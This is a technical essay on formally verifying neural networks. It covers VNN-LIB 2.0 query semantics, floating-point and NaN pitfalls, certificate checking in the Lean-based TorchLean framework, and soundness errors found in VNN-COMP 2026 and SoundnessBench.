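Let N be the network declarations in a query and A its assertions. M assigns a model file to each declared network, and X assigns an array of numbers to each declared input. Running the models on X gives a value to every output and hidden variable. Roy and colleagues call the resulting table of values the environment, Δ(N, M, X). The meaning of the query is then

```
query(M)  =  there is an X such that every assertion a in A
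             is true in Δ(N, M, X)
```

For the valve, the input X = (2.5, 0) gives an environment that contains X[0,0] = 2.5 and X[0,1] = 0. The network computes z₁ = 2.5, h₁ = 2.5, z₂ = −5 and h₂ = 0, so the environment also contains Y[0,0] = 0. The first four assertions are true, but the fifth, which requires Y[0,0] to be at least 0.25, is false. The query is unsatisfiable because the fifth assertion is false for every X that meets the first four.

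An "unsat" answer therefore covers every input of the declared type. A "sat" answer must include arrays only for the inputs, because the models determine everything else.

With a precise meaning, we can check practices that seemed safe, such as negating a property by reversing its comparison, so that "y is at most 0.5" becomes "y is greater than 0.5". This can fail because of NaN ("not a number"), a special floating-point value that results from calculations such as 0/0. Under the usual rules, any order comparison with NaN is false. If the network outputs NaN, the property "y is at most 0.5" fails, but "y is greater than 0.5" is also false. The query therefore doesn't cover this violation, and a verifier could correctly report "unsat" for a network that outputs NaN on every input.

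The engineer can repair the query with an odd-looking alternative:

```
(assert (or (> Y[0,0] 0.5) (!= Y[0,0] Y[0,0])))
```

Under the usual rules, NaN is the only value that is not equal to itself, so the second part is true exactly when the output is NaN.

### Network theories

The definition above depends on "running the models", but ONNX has no formal definition of what its operators compute, and it changes regularly. Roy and colleagues deal with both problems by writing the standard in terms of an unknown network theory, Ψ, and specifying exactly what such a theory must provide. They call the standard's dependence on Ψ parameterisation.

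| | Syntax | Typing | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number types | The list of types, such as float32 | When a written constant belongs to a type | The set of values in each type |
| Tensors (arrays) | How to store one | When an array has a given type and shape | The mathematical array that each stored one stands for |
| Models | How to store one, and which of its outputs are final | When a model has the declared inputs and outputs, and when two models are isomorphic | The function that the model computes |
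| Values inside a model | How to name one | When a model contains one with a given name and type | The function that computes it from the inputs |
| Operations | | | Comparisons and arithmetic |

Most of these cells are easy to fill, but the functions are hard because every operator needs an exact definition, including its attributes, defaults and rounding.

Each version of the ONNX operator set has its own theory. The query doesn't state the version, because the solver can read it from the model file. If a query uses several files with different versions, the solver should stop with an error, though the standard's developers are discussing how to relax this. The same VNN-LIB text can therefore mean something different when someone exports the network with a newer operator set, so a report of a verification result has to record both the VNN-LIB version and the ONNX version.

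Some facts about queries hold for every network theory, so people can prove them today. Suppose a query contains an assertion "b or c", and we make two copies of the query, replacing the assertion with b in one and with c in the other. The original has a solution exactly when at least one copy does, because all three have the same environments. Vehicle relies on this fact when it writes one query for each way of violating the crosswind property.

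Moving a term across an inequality can change whether it holds in floating-point arithmetic. In exact arithmetic, x + 1 ≤ y and x ≤ y − 1 always agree. But if x and y are both 16,777,216 in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, x + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216, so the first inequality is true, while y − 1 is exactly 16,777,215, so the second is false. Vehicle moves a term this way when it shifts the 4 in the car's condition to the other side, so a proof that its translation is correct has to assume exact arithmetic or account for the rounding.

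### Real-valued queries

Many solvers treat a network as a function on real numbers, with no rounding at all. By the standard's own definition, such a solver answers a float32 query incorrectly whenever rounding changes the result. Excluding these solvers would have excluded much of the field. Version 2.0 instead includes a special type, "real":

```
(declare-input X real [1,2])
```

A query that uses this type must use it everywhere. By choosing it, the query's author explicitly allows the solver to ignore rounding and accepts that the running network may behave differently.

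For example, a network might add 100,000,000 to its input and then subtract 100,000,000. The input is between 1 and 3, and the output must be at least 0.5. In exact arithmetic the output equals the input, so the property holds and the real-valued query has no solution. In 32-bit arithmetic, the numbers just above 100,000,000 are 8 apart, so the sum rounds back to 100,000,000 and the output is 0. Every input in the region is then a solution of the float32 query. Both verdicts are correct, and the reader can tell which one they have from the type in the file.

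The types also help locate faults in file readers. An earlier example had the network y = ReLU(10x), inputs from 0 to 0.7 and the property that y stays below 7. In a real-valued query, 0.7 is exact, so x = 0.7 is a solution. In a float32 query, the largest permitted input is about 0.699999988. Ten times that is about 6.99999988, which float32 arithmetic rounds to 7, so this query has a solution too. The faulty reader rounded the bound but calculated exactly, and found no solution. Its result matches neither meaning, so its developers can't defend it as a different reading of the format.

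Roy and colleagues build a second network theory from the first. Its only number type is "real", a model fits a declaration if the shapes match, and a function assigns a real-valued meaning to each model. They assume that this function exists but don't define it. The real-valued meaning of addition or ReLU is obvious, but a compressed network contains steps that round on purpose, and its real-valued version could either keep that rounding or drop it. Until the standard or a theory specifies which, two solvers can give different answers to the same real-valued query, and the developers of both can claim that their solver complies.

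### What the definition leaves open

The solver matches declared inputs to the ONNX file by their order. Suppose a heater's power is ReLU(target − measured), where both inputs are temperatures on a scale from 0 to 1. To protect the wiring, the power must not exceed 0.5 when the target is high and the room is cold:

```
(declare-network heater
  (declare-input  target   float32 [1,1])
  (declare-input  measured float32 [1,1])
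  (declare-output power    float32 [1,1]))

(assert (>= target[0,0] 0.9))
(assert (<= target[0,0] 1.0))
(assert (>= measured[0,0] 0.0))
(assert (<= measured[0,0] 0.1))
(assert (> power[0,0] 0.5))
```

The real power is at least 0.8 throughout this region, so the property is false. If the ONNX file lists the measured temperature first, the solver applies the high range to the measured temperature and the low range to the target. The power is then always 0, and the solver reports "unsat". The type checker accepts the query because both inputs have the same type and shape. A proof that the solver follows the standard wouldn't catch the error either, because the standard prescribes this matching.

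The 2023 rule that names must match could have caught the swap. Roy and colleagues dropped it deliberately, since names often change during export and every change would break the query. I would keep their change but let query writers add an input's ONNX name if they want it checked, as they already must for hidden values. The matching appears not to have changed since then, as the page for the official Python package, *VNN-LIB Python*, still listed 2.0 as the newest supported version of the standard in October 2026. The type "real" makes the problem slightly worse. With ordinary types, the checker would reject a swap between an integer input and a floating-point one, but in a real-valued query it compares only the shapes.

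The link between the definition and the software is also informal. Roy and colleagues wrote the whole standard in Agda, which forces every rule to be complete and consistent with the others. An archive holds the version that accompanies their paper, *VNNLIB 2.0* (2026). The printed paper contains a slip that human readers will correct by guessing what was meant, but a program needs the correct rule. The rule for "isomorphic-to", which compares only shapes, ends with the phrase "equal-to". Read literally, it would let two "equal" networks have different number types, and no rule would ever accept "isomorphic-to".

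Solvers, however, don't run the Agda code. They can use the standard's C++ library or its Python and Julia versions. According to Daggitt's 2025 request for comment, a program generated the parser from the grammar, which makes a mismatch in the syntax less likely. No proof connects the library to the Agda definition. The library stops after type-checking, so each solver's developers have to implement the meaning of a query themselves.

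The Python package can also rewrite a query's arithmetic into linear form, turn nested "and" and "or" into a list of cases, and convert the query to the format of earlier competitions. Turning a query into a list of cases preserves its meaning for every network theory if the code is correct. Rewriting arithmetic may move terms across an inequality, which can change the meaning of a float32 query. The package's feature list does not restrict this step to type "real".

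The largest gap is the network theory. Roy and colleagues leave a place for a formal theory of ONNX but don't supply one. A working group has been preparing definitions for part of ONNX since 2024, but as of May 2026 it had not announced a release date. The libraries published with the standard don't supply the theory either, because they handle only the query text. The meaning of a particular ONNX file is therefore still defined only as "whatever function this model computes".

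The slot may also be too narrow for floating-point arithmetic. A theory must assign one function to each model, so each input has one correct output. In practice, the output can depend on the order in which a program adds numbers. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 100,000,000, 1 and −100,000,000 from left to right gives 0, but adding the two large numbers first gives 1. VNN-COMP's fixed replay environment makes its results reproducible, but it doesn't establish which output is correct. A theory could prescribe one order of addition, but then it would describe only programs that add in that order. A theory that allowed a set of outputs for each input would be more realistic, but the current definition doesn't permit this.

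The definition is useful despite these gaps. A proof about a compiler can treat Ψ as unknown and still rule out a missing "or" or a lost negation, because neither mistake depends on what the network computes. But a proof about the program that reads the ONNX file can't start until somebody defines Ψ.

### How far the field has switched

The format's developers made switching fairly easy. According to Daggitt's announcement, an existing solver needs to add one of the libraries, update the code that traverses the property, and support the new command-line format. Daggitt claims that the parsers are 2 to 1,000 times faster than those in some existing solvers. He also planned to send a team of students to help solver developers in early 2026. By VNN-COMP 2026, an OCaml parser was available as well as the C++, Python and Julia libraries.

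That competition was the first large test. All 24 benchmarks in its regular track came in both versions of the format, but four of the six in its extended track came only in version 2.0. Judging by their names, these four use the new features: nonlinear arithmetic for a cruise controller, isomorphic networks, monotonicity and several kinds of input. They make up 200 of the competition's 3,618 instances, about 5.5 percent.

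The tools vary in how far they have adopted version 2.0. PyRAT, which came third, added support for multiple inputs, multiple networks and the more complex properties. CORA entered the benchmarks on isomorphic networks and monotonicity. Despite the shared libraries, Agate, a new framework, reads version 2.0 with its own parser, which did not support strict inequalities at the time. SobolBox still accepts only version 1.0.

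Ladner and colleagues report that the tools could handle most of the version 2.0 benchmarks. When a tool encountered something it didn't recognise, it used the version 1.0 file instead. This fallback is practical for a competition but undermines the purpose of the new format, because the verdict then applies to a file without a formal meaning. It also means each property exists in two files, and a mistake in one could go unnoticed. The organisers aim to use only version 2.0 next year.

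The standard also includes a command that makes a solver list the features it supports. The *VNN-LIB Solver Database* installs each registered solver, runs this command and stores the output, so engineers can search for solvers that handle, for example, convolutions and polynomial constraints. The database records the developers' claims, which help engineers choose a tool but are not evidence that the tool interprets those features correctly.

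Roy and colleagues have also received a proposal for a standard certificate format. If the standard adopts one, an independent checker could read the VNN-LIB and ONNX files itself instead of taking the query from the solver whose work it checks.

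## Fourth view: define the network inside the proof assistant

VNN-LIB 2.0 has a place for a definition of what an ONNX file computes, but nobody has supplied one yet. George and colleagues avoid needing one by defining the network in Lean, which is a programming language as well as a proof assistant. In their framework, TorchLean, people write a network in a style much like PyTorch's, then run it, train it, bound its outputs and prove theorems about it from that one definition. George and colleagues argue that this removes the risk of an exported copy differing from the original network, because there is no exported copy. Their paper first appeared in February 2026, and they have since revised it.

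An exported copy can differ from the original network in ways that are hard to notice. One common export method, tracing, runs the network on a sample input and records the operations. Suppose the valve's controller used one set of weights below 250 kilopascals and another set above. A trace at 210 kilopascals would contain only the first set, and a verifier could prove a property of the exported file that fails on the real controller at 280. TorchLean's verification graphs can't contain a branch that depends on the data either, so the user would have to rewrite the controller. But the rewriting would happen in Lean, where someone could prove that the two versions agree.

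### One graph, several kinds of number

TorchLean converts a program into a list of nodes. Each node has an operator, the shape of its result and the indices of its input nodes, which must come earlier in the list. An evaluator can therefore compute the nodes from top to bottom, and a proof can use induction in the same order.

An array is a function from positions to numbers, and its type contains its shape. The definition has no storage order, so row-major and column-major order can't be confused inside Lean, though they can still be confused in a program that imports weights from elsewhere.

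Each operator has an exact definition for a chosen kind of number. Applying the definitions in order gives the function that the whole graph G computes, its denotation, written ⟦G⟧. The same graph has a denotation over the real numbers, over 32-bit floating-point numbers and over intervals. For the valve network, with a pressure of 2.1 and a temperature of 0.1 on the network's scale, they look like this:

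| Node | Real numbers | 32-bit numbers | Intervals, for the whole input region |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ = x₁ − x₂ | 2 | 1.99999988 | 1 to 4 |
| h₁ = ReLU(z₁) | 2 | 1.99999988 | 1 to 4 |
| z₂ = −2·h₁ | −4 | −3.99999976 | −8 to −2 |
| h₂ = ReLU(z₂) | 0 | 0 | 0 to 0 |
| y = h₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 to 0 |

The last column covers every permitted pressure and temperature at once, as the interval calculation in the first section did. This method is called interval bound propagation (IBP). It is sound if each operator's rule returns an interval that contains the true result whenever the inputs lie in their intervals. George and colleagues prove this condition for a set of operators, and induction over the list extends the result to the whole graph.

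The scaling can also be part of the graph. If the first node of the cooling fan's network divides the temperature by 100, users can state the property in degrees, and no separate script has to convert the bounds. The real controller still has to use the same division.

### From an accepted certificate to the property

For certificates, George and colleagues aim at theorems of this form, where C is the certificate and Φ the property:

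```
checkCert(G, Φ, C) = true   implies   Φ(⟦G⟧)
```

Unlike the soundness theorem for Marabou's proof trees, this statement contains the network and the property, so it doesn't rely on an unproved step to convert them into a matrix.

TorchLean proves parts of this. Its theorem for interval bounds covers every graph built from the supported operators. For tighter bounds, it proves the rules for only some operators. It also proves that converting a program to a graph preserves the program's meaning, but only for a restricted class of programs without higher-order features. A proof for arbitrary TorchLean programs is future work. Outside the proved class, the user again has a program and a graph with no proof that they agree.

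TorchLean's *Verification*, a chapter of the project's guide, presents the possible claims as a ladder:

1. The file runs.
2. The graph is well formed and its shapes fit.
3. A checker accepts a concrete certificate.
4. A theorem turns that acceptance into a statement about ⟦G⟧.
5. A further argument connects the theorem's arithmetic to the arithmetic of the running program.

Defining the network in Lean also allows proofs about its layers, for which Vehicle's developers saw no practical need. One theorem in TorchLean shows that FlashAttention, as defined mathematically, gives the same result as ordinary attention. Attention is the central operation in language models, and FlashAttention is a faster way to compute it. This kind of theorem seems to meet a practical need, because engineers often replace operations with faster versions. The theorem doesn't cover the graphics-card code that performs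 the fast computation.

### Thirty MNIST instances

George and colleagues tested the framework on 30 problems in VNN-COMP's format that use fully connected networks for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The methods return either "safe" or "unknown" and don't look for counterexamples.

| Method | Program that computes the bounds | Proved safe, out of 30 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | Lean | 0 | 6.05 s |
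| CROWN | Lean | 6 | 22.60 s |
| CROWN with imported α values | Lean | 6 | 14.21 s |
| α-CROWN on a processor | External | 13 | 8.39 s |
| α-CROWN on a graphics card | External | 13 | 7.67 s |

IBP proves nothing here, probably because intervals don't track how values depend on each other. In an example from TorchLean's guide, an input x lies between 0 and 1 and the two class scores are x and x − 0.1, so the first class always wins by 0.1. IBP bounds the first score between 0 and 1 and the second between −0.1 and 0.9, which doesn't rule out the first class losing by 0.9. CROWN bounds each value by linear functions of the input, so it can subtract one score from the other before computing the bound. The x cancels and the margin of 0.1 remains.

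A ReLU whose input z can be negative or positive is not linear, so CROWN encloses it between two straight lines. For the lower line, any α from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, ReLU(z) ≥ α·z. The best α depends on the property. Take x between 0 and 1 and the output

```
m = ReLU(x − 0.5) − 0.5x + 0.3
```

with the property m > 0. The true minimum is 0.05, at x = 0.5. The lower line leads to these results:

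```
α = 0      m ≥ 0.3 − 0.5x       so  m ≥ −0.2     not proved
α = 1      m ≥ 0.5x − 0.2       so  m ≥ −0.2     not proved
α = 0.5    m ≥ 0.05             so  m ≥  0.05    proved
```

An α-CROWN program searches for good values of α, one for each such neuron. A large network can have thousands of these neurons, so this numerical optimisation takes a lot of computation and is best done on a graphics card.

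### Why the external results have to be replayed

The 13 external results come from a program that rounds numbers and may contain bugs. On its own, a "safe" result from this program is no better supported than an "unsat" from any other verifier. TorchLean's *External Tools and FFI* gives the project's general rule that anything Lean did not check remains a named assumption.

In a replay, the external program exports its bounds and α values, and Lean recomputes each node's bounds from those of the nodes before it, without repeating the search. In the example above, Lean would receive α = 0.5 and do one line of arithmetic. A poor but valid α only weakens the bound. An invalid one, such as 1.2, could make the bound false, because at z = 0.5 the supposed lower line would be at 0.6 while the ReLU is at 0.5. The theorem about the lower line assumes that α is between 0 and 1, so Lean can't apply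 it to such a value.

The table lists the 13 as results of the external program, and none of the Lean-checked methods proves more than 6. Importing the α values made the Lean run faster but did not increase the number it proved. George and colleagues expect further progress to need more data from the external tool, such as better bounds on the values inside the network or a split of the problem into cases.

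The strongest verifiers divide the problem into cases. The external verifier α,β-CROWN cuts the input region into boxes, called leaves, and bounds the output on each. The TorchLean paper describes a checker that validates the bounds on every leaf and confirms that the leaves cover the region. As of May 2026, the file format described in TorchLean's *Verification Certificates* supports much less. Lean checks that each leaf lies inside the root box, that the numbers in the file pass the verifier's own test for a finished leaf, and that the array sizes match. It does not recompute the bounds, so their correctness still depends on the verifier.

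The printed format has no field for the network, so these checks would give the same answer whichever network the bounds came from. They also don't test whether the leaves cover the whole region. Suppose the region runs from 0 to 1 and the leaves are 0 to 0.3, 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.7 to 1. If the exporter lost the middle leaf, the file would still pass. If it lost the last one, the root box would shrink to 0 to 0.7, because the exporter calculates the root from the leaves. The guide calls this a structural check and defers stronger checks, so an accepted leaf file is not a proof about a network.

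### A classifier for 8-by-8 digits

The second experiment used a smaller collection of digits, with 64 numbers per image. The classifier is linear, meaning each of its ten scores is a weighted sum of the 64 numbers plus a constant, so it has 650 trained numbers in all. It labels 349 of 360 test images correctly. For 318 of them, Lean's checker confirmed that the label stays the same when every input number changes by up to 0.02. Each check took 0.032 milliseconds on average.

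The checker compares the lowest possible score of the correct class with the highest possible score of every other class. Since it bounds the scores separately, some of the 31 remaining correctly classified images may also be robust. For a linear classifier, subtracting the two scores first would give an exact answer with almost no extra computation.

This experiment tests whether Lean can take a certificate from an outside program and return an accepted claim. It doesn't test the difficult part of verification, because a network without ReLUs has no cases to split and no α to choose. George and colleagues do not claim to compete with specialised verifiers.

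### What stays trusted in the MNIST runs

In the MNIST experiment, a Python script reads the ONNX and VNN-LIB files and writes the network's structure and weights, the input region and the output constraints to a JSON file. Lean builds its graph from that JSON file and does not read the original files.

Most of the encoding errors described earlier can therefore happen here too. If the script ignores the slope of a Leaky ReLU or loses one alternative of an "or", Lean will reason correctly about the wrong network or the wrong property. On imported benchmarks, TorchLean is in much the same position as Marabou's checker, which also receives its query from ordinary code. TorchLean's one practical advantage is that the script is separate from the search and outputs a file that people can inspect.

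The arithmetic is a second assumption. The MNIST runs used Lean's built-in 64-bit floating-point numbers, which run as compiled machine code and have no definition in Lean's kernel. Rounding can hide a violation. The network y = x + 2⁻⁶⁰, with x between 0 and 1, violates the property y ≤ 1 at x = 1, by less than 10⁻¹⁸. But 1 + 2⁻⁶⁰ rounds to 1 in 64-bit arithmetic, so a program that computes the upper bound this way accepts the property.

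Such a thin margin is unlikely in 30 MNIST instances, although researchers have used numerical errors to refute robustness claims about verified networks. George and colleagues chose the fast numbers to demonstrate the interface, not to make claims about a deployed program.

The arithmetic also affects what "Lean-verified", the paper's label for the first three rows, can mean. According to the README of the current code, TorchLean's *Formalizing Neural Networks in Lean*, an accepted certificate gives a guarantee about the network only together with the checker's soundness theorem and that theorem's assumptions. A Lean proof also needs kernel-checked evidence that the certificate was accepted, and the kernel can't recompute a check that uses the built-in numbers. The six MNIST results are therefore on the third rung of the ladder, because a program written in Lean accepted them but they are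 not yet theorems.

TorchLean offers a slower alternative, a complete model of 32-bit arithmetic written in Lean, and proves that intervals computed with it enclose the exact results of the basic operations. One experiment uses the model with a neural controller and includes a stage that searches for inputs that violate a stability condition. This stage took about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch and about 1,212 seconds in TorchLean, roughly 80,000 times as long.

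### What has changed in the code

TorchLean's July 2026 README listed the MNIST checks in VNN-COMP style, but the current one doesn't mention them. The text may only have been shortened, but anyone who wants to repeat the experiment should first look for it in the code. The README also describes FloatLib, a library that supplies floating-point formats with several precisions and a tool that proves bounds on rounding errors, so the controller timing may be out of date.

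The most important change for this view is a Python command, "torchlean.compile". When a user adds it to an existing PyTorch or JAX model, TorchLean captures the computation as a graph and checks the graph's structure and types. PyTorch or JAX still runs the model. According to the README, these checks do not prove that the graph matches the Python program.

Capturing existing models makes TorchLean much easier to adopt, since few people will rewrite their models in Lean. But it brings back the second copy of the network that the framework was meant to remove. The formula in TorchLean's *Why Verification Matters*, that a checked artifact plus named assumptions implies a claim about the model, fits this situation better than the slogan of a single definition. For a captured model, one of those assumptions is that the capture was faithful.

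### The same idea in Isabelle

Brucker and Stell had already brought networks into a proof assistant in 2023, in *Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks for Classification in Isabelle/HOL*. According to George and colleagues, Brucker and Stell's tools import models into Isabelle/HOL, where users prove safety or correctness properties. Isabelle's public archive of proofs has an entry for the work.

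Brucker and Stell import a model made elsewhere, while TorchLean's preferred route is to create the model in the proof assistant. For an imported model, the kernel checks every proof about the imported definition, but this doesn't establish that the definition matches the original file. That needs a separate argument, either a comparison of outputs on sample inputs or a proof about the importer. Researchers have since proved a network converter correct for Rocq.

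### How large a network can a proof assistant handle?

Daggitt and colleagues report that the largest network verified purely in a proof assistant, Isabelle included, has a few hundred neurons, which corresponds to a few thousand weights. They give two reasons for the limit. First, proof assistants are good for dividing a problem into parts that people can understand separately, and a trained network has no such parts. Second, networks often have millions or billions of weights, so even writing one down as a definition in a proof assistant is impractical.

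TorchLean leaves the search for a proof to outside programs and only replays the result. This works well when the proof is hard to find, because an α-CROWN program may adjust its slopes hundreds of times, while the replay goes through the network once for each certificate. If the certificate divides the region into leaves, the replay time grows in proportion to the number of leaves.

Network size remains a problem because the replay still uses every weight. A fully connected layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so computing its bounds takes millions of multiplications. Compiled code does this in a fraction of a second, but a kernel would have to justify every step by its logical rules, and a software model of floating-point arithmetic is slow even without a kernel. The Imandra checker of Desmartin and colleagues was already slow on small networks.

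TorchLean's published results don't yet include a replay with full proofs beyond the old limit. The digits classifier is well within that limit, with 650 trained parameters. The MNIST runs were fast because they used compiled code and built-in numbers, which adds both to the trusted computing base. A convincing test would be to replay one of the 13 external MNIST results with sound rounding and have the kernel confirm the acceptance.

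## First point of dispute: how often do the steps before the solver go wrong?

The first view works only if errors in the front end are rare or easy to catch, and the other three assume that they are neither. Most of the recorded evidence is wrong verdicts, some from VNN-COMP and some from test problems whose answers were known in advance. These records seldom show which part of a verifier was at fault, so a reader has to work out the causes case by case.

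### How the competition decides that an answer is wrong

The organisers don't know the correct answer to most instances (an instance is one network, one property and a time limit), so they penalise a false "unsat" only if a competitor refutes it. The regular track of 2026 had 3,373 instances, and α,β-CROWN found violations in 1,182 of them, more than any other tool. On most of the other two thirds, a tool could have returned a false "unsat" without penalty.

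The rules for counterexamples also affect the count. Before 2026, the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed the constraints by up to a small fixed amount. Ladner and colleagues point out that this changes the problem. Suppose a network returns its input unchanged, the input is at most 1, and outputs of 1.00005 or more are forbidden. The property holds, but with a tolerance of 0.0001 on the input, x = 1.00005 counts as a counterexample. One tool could then prove the property and another could refute it, and both would be right under the rules. The exact input check of 2026 prevents this, so penalty counts from before and after the change measure different things.

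*The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) also report that tools were supposed to submit the network's output along with the input, but for some instances the output was missing or differed from the one ONNX Runtime computed. The organisers ignored the submitted outputs. The 2026 report describes the same complication.

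This is a reasonable way to score a competition, but it discards an easy test of the front end. Two programs that read the same ONNX file correctly should compute nearly the same output for the same input, so a large difference means the tool analysed a different function or wrote down the wrong numbers. The organisers could publish these differences without running anything new.

### The 1,135 penalties of 2026

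In the regular track of 2026, eight of the thirteen tools received penalties for wrong results or missing counterexamples:

| Tool | Answers counted as correct | Penalties | Where the penalties occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 254 | 955 | 17 benchmarks, 661 of them on safeNLP |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 | safeNLP 86, SoundnessBench 8 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 | safeNLP 54, three others 4 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 | SAT ReLU |
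| ACT | 1,558 | 10 | Distribution shift 7, ACAS Xu 3 |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 | cGAN |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 | SoundnessBench |

The organisers counted 24,380 answers as correct, including those from the five tools without penalties, so penalties make up 4.4 percent of all answers, or 0.7 percent without Agate. These percentages don't measure how often verdicts are wrong, because a tool gets a penalty for a correct verdict with a badly written counterexample but not for a false "unsat" that no competitor refuted.

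Only Agate's developer gives a cause, saying that a last-minute bug in the code that prepares counterexamples for output made them invalid. This explanation fits most of the numbers. On ACAS Xu, for example, 47 instances have known violations, and Agate received 46 penalties. If the explanation is right, the fault lies after the solver, and the verdicts themselves are correct.

It may not explain everything, though. α,β-CROWN proved the property in 62 of the 69 instances of ml4acopf, a benchmark about power grids. Agate received 15 penalties on the same benchmark, so at least eight were for instances where α,β-CROWN had proved the property. Agate may have misread some properties, since its parser didn't support strict inequalities, but the report doesn't give the cause.

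SobolBox's method could explain its two penalties even without a bug. It estimates the range of outputs from samples, and its developer describes its "unsat" results as "high-confidence but unsound".

That leaves 178 penalties without a stated cause. NeuralSAT and nnenum received 140 of them on safeNLP, a benchmark that tests whether networks correctly classify sentences, each encoded as 30 numbers. The networks have only 128 ReLUs, and two tools solved all 1,080 instances, so a difficult search is unlikely to explain these penalties.

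The stricter rule for inputs is a more likely explanation. If a tool places its counterexample on an upper bound of 0.3 in 32-bit arithmetic, rounding moves the point to about 0.300000012, just outside the region. The old tolerance would have allowed this, but the new rule can penalise it. The 2025 and 2026 reports also list the same version of NeuralSAT's code, so unless someone copied the entry from the year before, the rules changed and the tool did not. If this explanation is right, these verdicts were correct and the only error was in rounding; otherwise, some of them may be false claims of safety. The organisers have published each tool's result files, which could settle the question.

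### Planting a counterexample

A more direct test uses properties known to be false. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) train networks to misclassify one chosen point and classify nearly everything around it correctly. The property is robustness within a distance ε of a given input x₀. The chosen point violates this property, so any verifier that claims to have proved it is wrong.

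The difficulty is hiding the violation. Most verifiers begin with an adversarial attack, a search that starts from random inputs and moves each one step by step towards a wrong label. If the attack finds the planted point, the verifier reports a violation and never gets to the proof. The authors therefore proceed as follows:

1. They pick a random x₀ and a random label, then shift every input number up or down by between 98 and 100 percent of ε. The planted point lies close to a corner of the region. With 25 input numbers, the region has about 34 million corners.
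2. They train the network with two objectives. One makes the wrong class win at the planted point, but stops pushing once its score leads by 0.01, because a large lead would attract the attack. The other is adversarial training, which corrects the network wherever an attack succeeds.
3. The two objectives conflict, and repairing the network at one point often breaks it at another. The authors therefore train against the attack results of the last 300 rounds together. With only the latest round, they could not hide any counterexamples.
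4. They attack the finished network with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each, and with a second collection of attacks. They keep only the planted points that survive.

The benchmark contains 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks. It also contains 260 ordinary instances, so that developers can't assume every property is false.

Zhou and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and two versions of Marabou. Wrong claims appeared on five of the networks. Where the table gives two numbers, they ran the tool with two strategies for splitting cases.

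| Network | Hidden counterexamples | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | Marabou 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, ε = 0.2, 75 inputs | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average pooling, ε = 0.5, 25 inputs | 9 | 9 or 6 | 9 or 3 | 0 |
| Tanh, 75 inputs | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Vision transformer, 25 inputs | 10 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Vision transformer, 75 inputs | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou made no wrong claims. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because neither tool proved anything on the ordinary average-pooling instances either, and that version of Marabou doesn't support vision transformers.

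### Average pooling, from report to repair

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on the same networks because both calculate bounds with the same library, auto_LiRPA. An average-pooling layer slides a window over its input and averages the numbers inside. The window's size and the step by which it moves (the stride) are separate settings. The library assumed that they were equal, which means that windows never overlap. In the benchmark's networks they did overlap, and the library gave no warning.

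A simplified example shows how this can shrink a bound. Take three inputs between 0 and 1, a window of two and a step of one, and add up the averages:

```
correct:   (x₁ + x₂)/2 + (x₂ + x₃)/2     at most 2
assumed:   (x₁ + x₂)/2 + (x₃ + 0)/2      at most 1.5
```

In the second line, the next window starts at x₃, which has nothing to pair with. A verifier that calculates this way would "prove" that the output never exceeds 1.8, although the input (1, 1, 1) gives 2.

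Zhou and colleagues sent their test cases to the library's developers, who corrected the calculation. Both verifiers then adopted the new version. Before the correction, the faulty code was already in α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2024 competition.

This is the clearest documented case of an encoding error, although it is a borderline example of a front-end error. The operator had the right settings, but the library that interpreted it ignored one of them. A certificate would have helped only if the checker had gotten its equations from a correct reader, in which case the faulty bounds would have failed the check. If the equations had come from the same library, the checker would have accepted a valid proof about windows that don't overlap.

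### Marabou and the vision transformers

The second case began at the 2023 competition, where Marabou reported every property in a benchmark of vision transformers as proved. The α,β-CROWN team, which had proposed the benchmark, found that the results were unsound. According to Brix and colleagues, Marabou first calculated bounds for these networks, then passed the remaining problem to Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, which returned "infeasible" on problems that should have had solutions.

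The cause may have been an encoding error in the middle of the verifier, where Marabou wrote the problem incorrectly for Gurobi. It may instead have been a solver error, where Gurobi solved a correctly written problem incorrectly, perhaps through rounding. Marabou's developers suspected the interaction with the part of Gurobi that handles quadratic constraints. The cause was still unknown when Zhou and colleagues published their results, and the report of the 2024 competition says only that the team was looking into it.

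The benchmark did not catch the error because its creators had removed every instance on which an attack found a counterexample. This made it unlikely that any competitor would refute a false claim. The creators now warn that this version may not expose soundness problems.

The vision transformer benchmark is still in use. In 2026, the tool ACT reported all 200 of the benchmark's properties as proved, while α,β-CROWN managed 123. ACT may simply be better at this kind of network, but its results on another benchmark, about distribution shift, give some reason for doubt. There it proved all 64 properties that hold, found one of the eight violations, and received a penalty on each of the other seven. A tool that reports "unsat" too readily would produce this pattern, although invalid counterexamples would look the same in the table. On the vision transformers there was nothing to penalise, and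 the 200 answers count as correct.

### When verifiers agree

When the correct answers aren't known, the usual way to look for errors is to compare tools. *DelBugV* (2023) presents a method for shrinking a network that triggers a bug to a size people can inspect. When two verifiers disagree, the method runs the claimed counterexample on the network, much as VNN-COMP does. If the counterexample violates the property, the verifier that answered "unsat" is faulty. Otherwise, the verifier that answered "sat" is faulty. The other verifier then serves as the reference.

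The first half of this rule holds as long as the program that checks the counterexample reads the files correctly. The second half is weaker, because a bad counterexample from one tool doesn't show that the other tool's "unsat" is right. The rule also applies only when the tools disagree. On the average-pooling network with nine hidden counterexamples, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT agreed on nine false proofs when both split cases by activation. An engineer who used one to check the other would not have found the errors, and PyRAT gave no verdict on those instances.

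Tools can also share a faulty file. Several competition benchmarks contain networks that their authors rewrote to fit the format:

- LinearizeNN checks whether a controller stays close to a linear formula of its inputs. VNN-LIB 1.0 could not express this, so the authors added a connection that copies the inputs to the output, and a further layer that computes the formula.
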